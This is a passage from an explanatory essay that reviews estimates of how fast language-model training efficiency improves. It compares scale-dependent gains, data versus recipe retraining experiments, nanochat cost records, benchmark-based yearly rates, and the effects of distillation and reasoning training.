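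That objection is partly right. The preferred formula uses the same exponents for every kind of network, so if transformers improve faster with compute, it underestimates how much the largest ones gain from their size. Large models also tend to be recent, so the fit may attribute part of this gain to their date. But small recent models would not share the gain, and they would lower the estimated yearly trend. The size of the remaining error depends on how strongly compute and date are correlated in the data, and the commenter agrees that the correlation is strong.

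Ho and colleagues also fitted only the non-transformer models, which should remove the effect of the switch to transformers. The central estimate was a doubling every 8.8 months, almost the same as before, but the 95 percent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. With about half the data excluded, the result is too noisy to support either side.

Efficiency gains measured between models with equal performance are harder to explain as an artefact of scale. The compute needed to reach GPT-2's level halved about every six months. The later models used less compute than the earlier ones, so they can't have benefited from a transformer advantage that grows with compute. The estimated halving time may be too short, but scale dependence would not produce this trend.

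Byrnes's own check also suggests substantial progress at small scale. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source language model, matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software optimisation 2.5 and better data 8, though these are guesses that multiply to the known total. If the hardware factor is right, the other improvements cut the cost about 100-fold, halving it every 13 months. That is slower than the eight-month figure and includes a large contribution from data, but it is much faster than 30 percent a year.

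Another commenter objected that the experiments had tested only six improvements, while the field had produced more than 40. The commenter's examples came mainly from recent Chinese models and included Muon, a newer optimiser that the commenter credits with a twofold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023 and that most of these improvements came later. The objection therefore counts more against Byrnes's estimate of progress up to the present than against the explanation of the eight-month figure. Byrnes first put that progress at 3- to 5-fold, then raised the estimate to 10-fold after comments on the first version of the essay.

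In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho largely accepts that efficiency gains depend on scale, and writes that many gains once credited to a steady supply of new algorithms may have come from scaling up a handful of them. But Ho also notes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence does not explain well.

The eight-month figure probably overstates the pace of new inventions, perhaps by a lot, because efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. But calling the figure mostly an artefact is too strong, because larger training runs can't explain the savings at GPT-2's level or the nanochat result.

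### Progress when compute stops growing

Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) considers how fast methods would have improved if training runs had not grown. With the earlier version's numbers, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold when compute grows as it did historically, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months.

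Even the slower rate, a doubling every 13 months, depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Tillman notes that without the switch, the doubling time is vastly longer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the 13-month rate can't be used to estimate progress among the four models at fixed compute.

Tillman also thinks Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale dependence, because they gave mixture-of-experts designs a constant efficiency gain of 2x. One later study estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and another 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Both find that the gain grows with compute, but the second reports a larger gain at a smaller scale, so the size of the effect is unclear. This does not affect comparisons among the four dense models, but it does affect comparisons between them and newer models.

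If most important improvements depend on scale, larger training runs also make them easier to discover. A new method has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a small advantage is easy to miss. In Tillman's example, nobody invents the transformer before 2026, and even a badly built one then beats an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly overlook it.

It remains unclear how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. Methods have improved more slowly at fixed compute than the usual estimates imply, which suggests that progress would be slower. But larger training runs may allow new methods that have no counterpart at smaller scales, so the past may be a poor guide.

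Whether efficiency gains depend on the size of training runs matters for proposals to slow AI development by limiting that size. Some proposals assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit would then soon become less effective, so they also call for restrictions on research into better methods. If much of that decline depended on growing compute, a limit would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Tillman adds that the opposite policy, letting training runs grow while trying to hold back better methods, would probably work less well than its supporters expect.

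## Later measurements on knowledge and reasoning tests

Most of the estimates so far rely on perplexity, which is a poor guide when the training data change. In later studies, researchers therefore score models on questions and tasks. When they retrain GPT-2-era designs at small scale, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by less than a factor of two a year. Comparisons of models released since 2023 usually give rates several times higher.

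### Old recipes and new data

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment to separate the effects of better data from those of better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training dataset and one published training recipe (the network design, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and similar settings). The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of the same kind of web pages that GPT-2 trained on. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a far larger web crawl.

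The models were trained from scratch with different combinations of training recipe and text, at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Several model sizes were tried at each budget, and the best one was kept. All the models used GPT-2's vocabulary and a context of 2,048 tokens.

The researchers could not rank the finished models by loss, because some collections of text are easier to predict than others. They used OLMES, a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To measure a gain, they took the score that the older recipe or text reached with a given amount of compute, then found the least compute the newer one needed to match it. The ratio of the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain.

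| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year | Yearly range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold | 1.45–1.57 |
| Recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both together | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 |

With an efficiency gain of 1.57-fold a year, the compute needed for a fixed score halves every 18 months, compared with about every eight months in the 2024 study based on perplexity.

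The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but the joint gain in the bottom row is only about a third of that. The researchers describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88 percent of the variation in OLMES scores. But that result is for scores at a single budget, 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and it evidently does not carry over to compute savings. One possible reason is that the newest recipe and text together match the 2019 pair with only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and newer recipes may help little in runs that small.

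The credit for data therefore depends on whether it is counted before or after the recipe, a problem Shapley values are meant to solve. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, counting data first leaves only a 1.25-fold gain for the recipe, while counting the recipe first leaves a 4-fold gain for data. Averaging the two orders gives about 7-fold for data and 2.1-fold for the recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data then accounts for a little over 70 percent of the joint gain.

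Some results were odd. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but worse at 10^19 FLOP, though this reversal may be noise in the test scores. Training on the Pile gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. The Pile contains scientific papers, patents and parliamentary proceedings, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The researchers expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars, because they could tune only a few settings and small models are sensitive to the learning rate.

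### Why the measured rate is so low

The largest runs in the experiment used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Some newer features, such as OLMo-2's extra normalisation steps, may matter mainly in larger runs, where training is more likely to become unstable. The researchers suggest that better recipes helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can hardly measure that.

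The design also leaves out several kinds of progress. Every model had the same vocabulary, so the experiment could not measure gains from better ways of splitting text into tokens. It also could not measure changes that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, because they do not reduce training compute. The text collections were mostly different selections from Common Crawl, a web crawl, so the experiment did not test text written by paid experts or generated by other models. The researchers also warn that another choice of recipes, text or benchmarks could have given quite different numbers.

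The comparison also leaves out the Chinchilla correction, one of the larger known gains of the period. The researchers looked for the best model size at every budget, even for the 2019 recipe, so GPT-2's methods benefited from an allocation rule that nobody had published in 2019. This makes the comparison of recipes cleaner. The omission probably matters little at 10^19 FLOP, because the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules nearly agree there, but it would matter much more at Chinchilla's size.

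The gain from better training data could grow or shrink with model size. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model can learn from a great deal of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little that training has to repeat it dozens of times. Filtering could then help less, or even hurt.

However, the experiment barely measures the benefit of newer collections' larger size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A run like Chinchilla's would have to go through OpenWebText about 155 times, which would probably make the model much worse than one trained on a large modern collection.

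The experiment is therefore good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small models, but much weaker evidence about the pace of progress at the scale of Chinchilla or OPT-175B.

### Data aimed at the test

The view that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data predates the experiment. One argument for it compares the Chinese model family Qwen3 (2025) with Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Their architectures and training setups are nearly the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering material, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

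Companies' heavy spending on training data also suggests that it matters, since they would hardly pay so much for data that made little difference. Anson Ho noted in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But this spending does not show how much compute the data saved, and none of these arguments rests on a test that held compute and methods fixed. The retraining experiment held both fixed, at least for public web text.

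Gains from better data can be specific to the test, a problem that also affected perplexity on Wikipedia. Developers now choose or generate much of their text to resemble the tasks used to judge their models. A model trained on thousands of exam-style questions will do better on exams, but it may be no better at other tasks and could be worse at some, such as recognising obscure forum posts from 2008. A gain on OLMES therefore shows improvement only on the kinds of question OLMES contains. Ho's essay gives this concern some weight, but not much, because models carry over at least some of what they learn to other tasks.

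### Matching GPT-2 for less than $100

Nanochat allows a comparison with the original GPT-2 instead of a retrained imitation. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, set out to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. On 29 January 2026, a nanochat model beat that score after 3.04 hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At about $24 an hour, the run cost $73, compared with $43,000 to train GPT-2.

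The project's own page, *nanochat*, lists a new record of 2.02 hours on 4 March. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, gives a later record of 1.65 hours on 14 March, and Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* attributes that improvement to changes found by an AI agent. At $24 an hour, 1.65 hours costs about $40, less than a thousandth of GPT-2's cost.

| Date in 2026 | Training time | Main change | CORE score |
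|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 hours | First record | 0.2585 |
| 2 February | 2.91 hours | Larger model, less precise arithmetic | 0.2578 |
| 5 February | 2.76 hours | More text in each training step | 0.2602 |
| 4 March | 2.02 hours | Different training text | 0.2571 |
| 14 March | 1.65 hours | Changes found by an AI agent | 0.2626 |

Switching the training text to ClimbMix, a collection from Nvidia, cut the time by 27 percent, far more than either of the two previous changes. The switch also illustrates why loss is a poor measure when the data change. Loss on held-out text fell by nearly 4 percent, probably just because the new text was easier to predict, while the CORE score went down slightly.

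Karpathy tested many ideas on smaller models that take about five minutes to train, and many, but not all, also worked in the full run. The best value for one optimiser setting was different in the larger model, and Karpathy concluded that tuning has to be checked at the target size. Because some ideas failed to transfer even between models this small, results from nanochat may be weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

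### Cheaper training and effective compute

Effective compute is measured in operations, not dollars or hours, so the 600-fold fall in cost is not a 600-fold gain in efficiency. The table shows which of the four factors in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* count as gains in efficiency.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Does it add to effective compute? |
|---|---|---|
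| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | No, a dollar buys more operations |
| Software optimisation | 2.5-fold | Mostly no, the chips spend less time idle |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | Yes |
| Better data | 8-fold | Yes, under the usual definition |

The last two factors multiply to 40. Over seven years, that is about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving every 16 months. This is close to the rate in the retraining experiment, which is encouraging, but the four factors are only guesses.

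The hardware figures provide a partial check. If OpenAI used 32 TPU boards for 168 hours, the boards could have performed at most 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision of nanochat's first record, so eight of them could perform at most 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP in 3.04 hours. Given the cost of each run, nanochat's hardware could perform about 6.3 times as many FLOP per dollar as OpenAI's, which is very close to Byrnes's guess for hardware.

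That leaves a 94-fold fall in potential operations. To estimate the fall in actual operations, we need the utilisation of both runs. At 50 percent utilisation, nanochat would have used about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The central estimate for GPT-2 is 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain would be about 70-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. Given the uncertainty about GPT-2's compute, the gain could be between 14-fold and about 190-fold, or 1.5- to 2.1-fold a year.

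A 70-fold gain is much larger than the 15-fold gain in the retraining experiment. Part of the difference may come from how OpenAI trained GPT-2. If OpenAI really trained it for about 42 passes through the same text, most of the compute went into repeated text, which improves a model less with each pass. The retraining experiment used GPT-2's recipe with a well-chosen model size and enough fresh text, which avoided this inefficiency. Nanochat's optimiser and training text are also newer than many of those in the experiment.

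Confusing cost with efficiency can lead to double-counting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that improvements were worth about a 4-fold increase in compute each year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes work that only keeps growing clusters of chips busy. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent utilisation. It buys more, utilisation drops to 40 percent because the chips now wait for one another, and engineers bring it back to 60 percent, making training 1.5 times as fast. The growth in physical compute already includes that improvement, so counting it again as algorithmic progress would inflate effective compute by 50 percent.

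Byrnes has no inside knowledge of Anthropic's training, so this is only a guess about what Amodei meant. Amodei may also have included better data, or meant that the rate had risen to 4-fold only recently.

The NanoGPT speedrun, an older contest that inspired nanochat's leaderboard, shows how far training time can diverge from effective compute. Contestants race to train a model, which started out as the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Some of the 77 records came from better optimisers or network designs, and others came from faster software. One record came from upgrading PyTorch, the programming library used for the training, which saved 2.4 percent.

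In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints retrieved from short sequences of tokens (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). This is a real improvement at the task, but the 2024 study of algorithmic progress excluded models that look up text. Counting the whole fall from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds as a gain in efficiency would imply that the compute needed halved about every three and a half months. METR doubts that we can learn much from a model with 124 million parameters about what matters above 100 billion.

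### Rates for models released since 2023

Researchers studying newer models have to rely on published results, because retraining the models would cost too much. They also need a measure of capability that stays useful for longer than a single benchmark, since the best models soon answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues solved this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50 percent when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability grows. Many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so the scale can be used to compare an early model with a late one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

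To estimate algorithmic progress, they then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k describes how much a model improves with extra compute, and b describes the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

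Because k is in the exponent, small changes in it change the result a lot. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a rate of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family has a k of 0.12, which gives 20-fold. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They also tried several other methods.

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
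| Main method, most capable models | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Main method, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3–40 |
| k estimated from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1–6.5 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7–40 |
| Matching later models to earlier ones | About 10-fold | 2–400 |

Each approach has a weakness. Estimating k from all models uses far more data, but later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The fit therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates the rate of progress in methods. The single regression has to separate the effects of compute and date, which is difficult because the two rose together. Every approach except direct matching also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every size. The table is stronger evidence for a rate of several-fold a year than for any particular number.

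*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) relies entirely on matching. The essay combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of the line through those models gives the rate of progress at that score.

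The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The highest comes from a line that starts with xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later using, by estimate, about a tenth of the compute. The rate is so high because Grok 3 used far more compute than that score required, not because training became ten times as efficient in a week.

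A commenter argued that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, caused the high overall rate. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The result is still biased towards fast progress, because the method keeps whichever model appears to have used the least compute. A later model is therefore more likely to set the trend if its compute is underestimated.

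Scher also distinguishes progress at the frontier from catching up, which means reaching a capability that someone else has already demonstrated. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Effective compute is more useful for estimating how much further the best developers can get with the same compute. Progress at the frontier could be slower than catching up. Scher's overall estimate for catching up is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

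Comparing two models avoids fitting a trend, but the result depends on the pair. The small OpenAI model that Ho compared with GPT-3 is gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025. Ho estimated how much compute earlier GPT models would have needed to match its MMLU score, which gave the gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Over the five years between the models, that compounds to about 40- to 4,000-fold. Unlike the earlier GPT models used in the estimate, gpt-oss-20b was also trained in reasoning, and it may have learned from a larger model's outputs.

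Ho's best guess is that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This estimate is meant to cover all of training, whereas most published estimates cover the later stages only partly. But Ho finds the implications hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a broadly similar design to GPT-2, came out almost six years after it. At 10-fold a year, training would have become about a million times as efficient in that time, compared with only about 14 times at the retraining experiment's rate of 1.57-fold a year.

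Neither figure is likely to be right for those two models. The experiment was too small to capture gains that appear only in large runs, and it left out everything after the first stage of training. The million-fold figure extends a guess about recent progress back over years when developers did much less of that later training. Ho thinks progress may have sped up as later training became more important. The combined benchmark scale somewhat supports this, since the capability of the best models rose about twice as fast after spring 2024 as before. But that rise includes the effect of more compute, so it does not show that efficiency improved twice as fast.

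### Distillation and training for reasoning

The usual compute count for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. Adding that compute would not fully solve the problem, since one large model can help train many small ones, and there is no obvious way to divide its training compute among them.

As Ho's essay points out, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities without giving access to higher ones at the same compute. Suppose the largest model in the world used 10^25 FLOP and a distilled model matches it with 10^24, an apparent 10-fold gain. If this were an ordinary efficiency gain, a new run of 10^25 FLOP would perform like a run of 10^26 with the old methods. But no model of that quality exists to learn from, so distillation alone cannot bring the new run to that level.

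Whether to include distilled models therefore depends on the purpose of the estimate. Scher includes them because developers trying to catch up will normally use whatever models already exist. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis, which related a model's capability to the compute in its own training run. Including them changed the main estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. This small difference may understate the effect of distillation, because companies often do not disclose it and some of the models in the main analysis may be distilled too.

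Developers use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to work through a long series of steps before they answer. Companies seldom publish how much compute this takes, so most estimates count only the earlier stage of training. Scher thinks the omission is harmless for most models up to late 2025, because the extra training probably took less than 10 percent of their total training compute, but names Grok 4 as an exception.

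The larger difficulty is that a reasoning model uses more compute every time it answers. Scher compares two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one used a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests when allowed to reason, which corresponds to a gain in training efficiency of about 40-fold a year. But it produced so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run on the tests than the older model. Higher running costs therefore offset some of the saving in training, and effective compute leaves them out.

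Scher considers this a minor issue because a single task usually costs little to run and many risks depend on whether a model can do the task at all. The commenter who questioned the role of Grok 3 disagreed because the cost of running a model is often significant for economically useful work. The fairest comparison of training compute would hold the compute per answer fixed, but published benchmark scores seldom allow that.

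Some improvements cannot be expressed as effective compute. Byrnes lists image handling and the use of outside tools among the changes that are hard to express as efficiency. No amount of training on text would have enabled GPT-2 to read a photograph, so there is no compute-equivalent gain to calculate.
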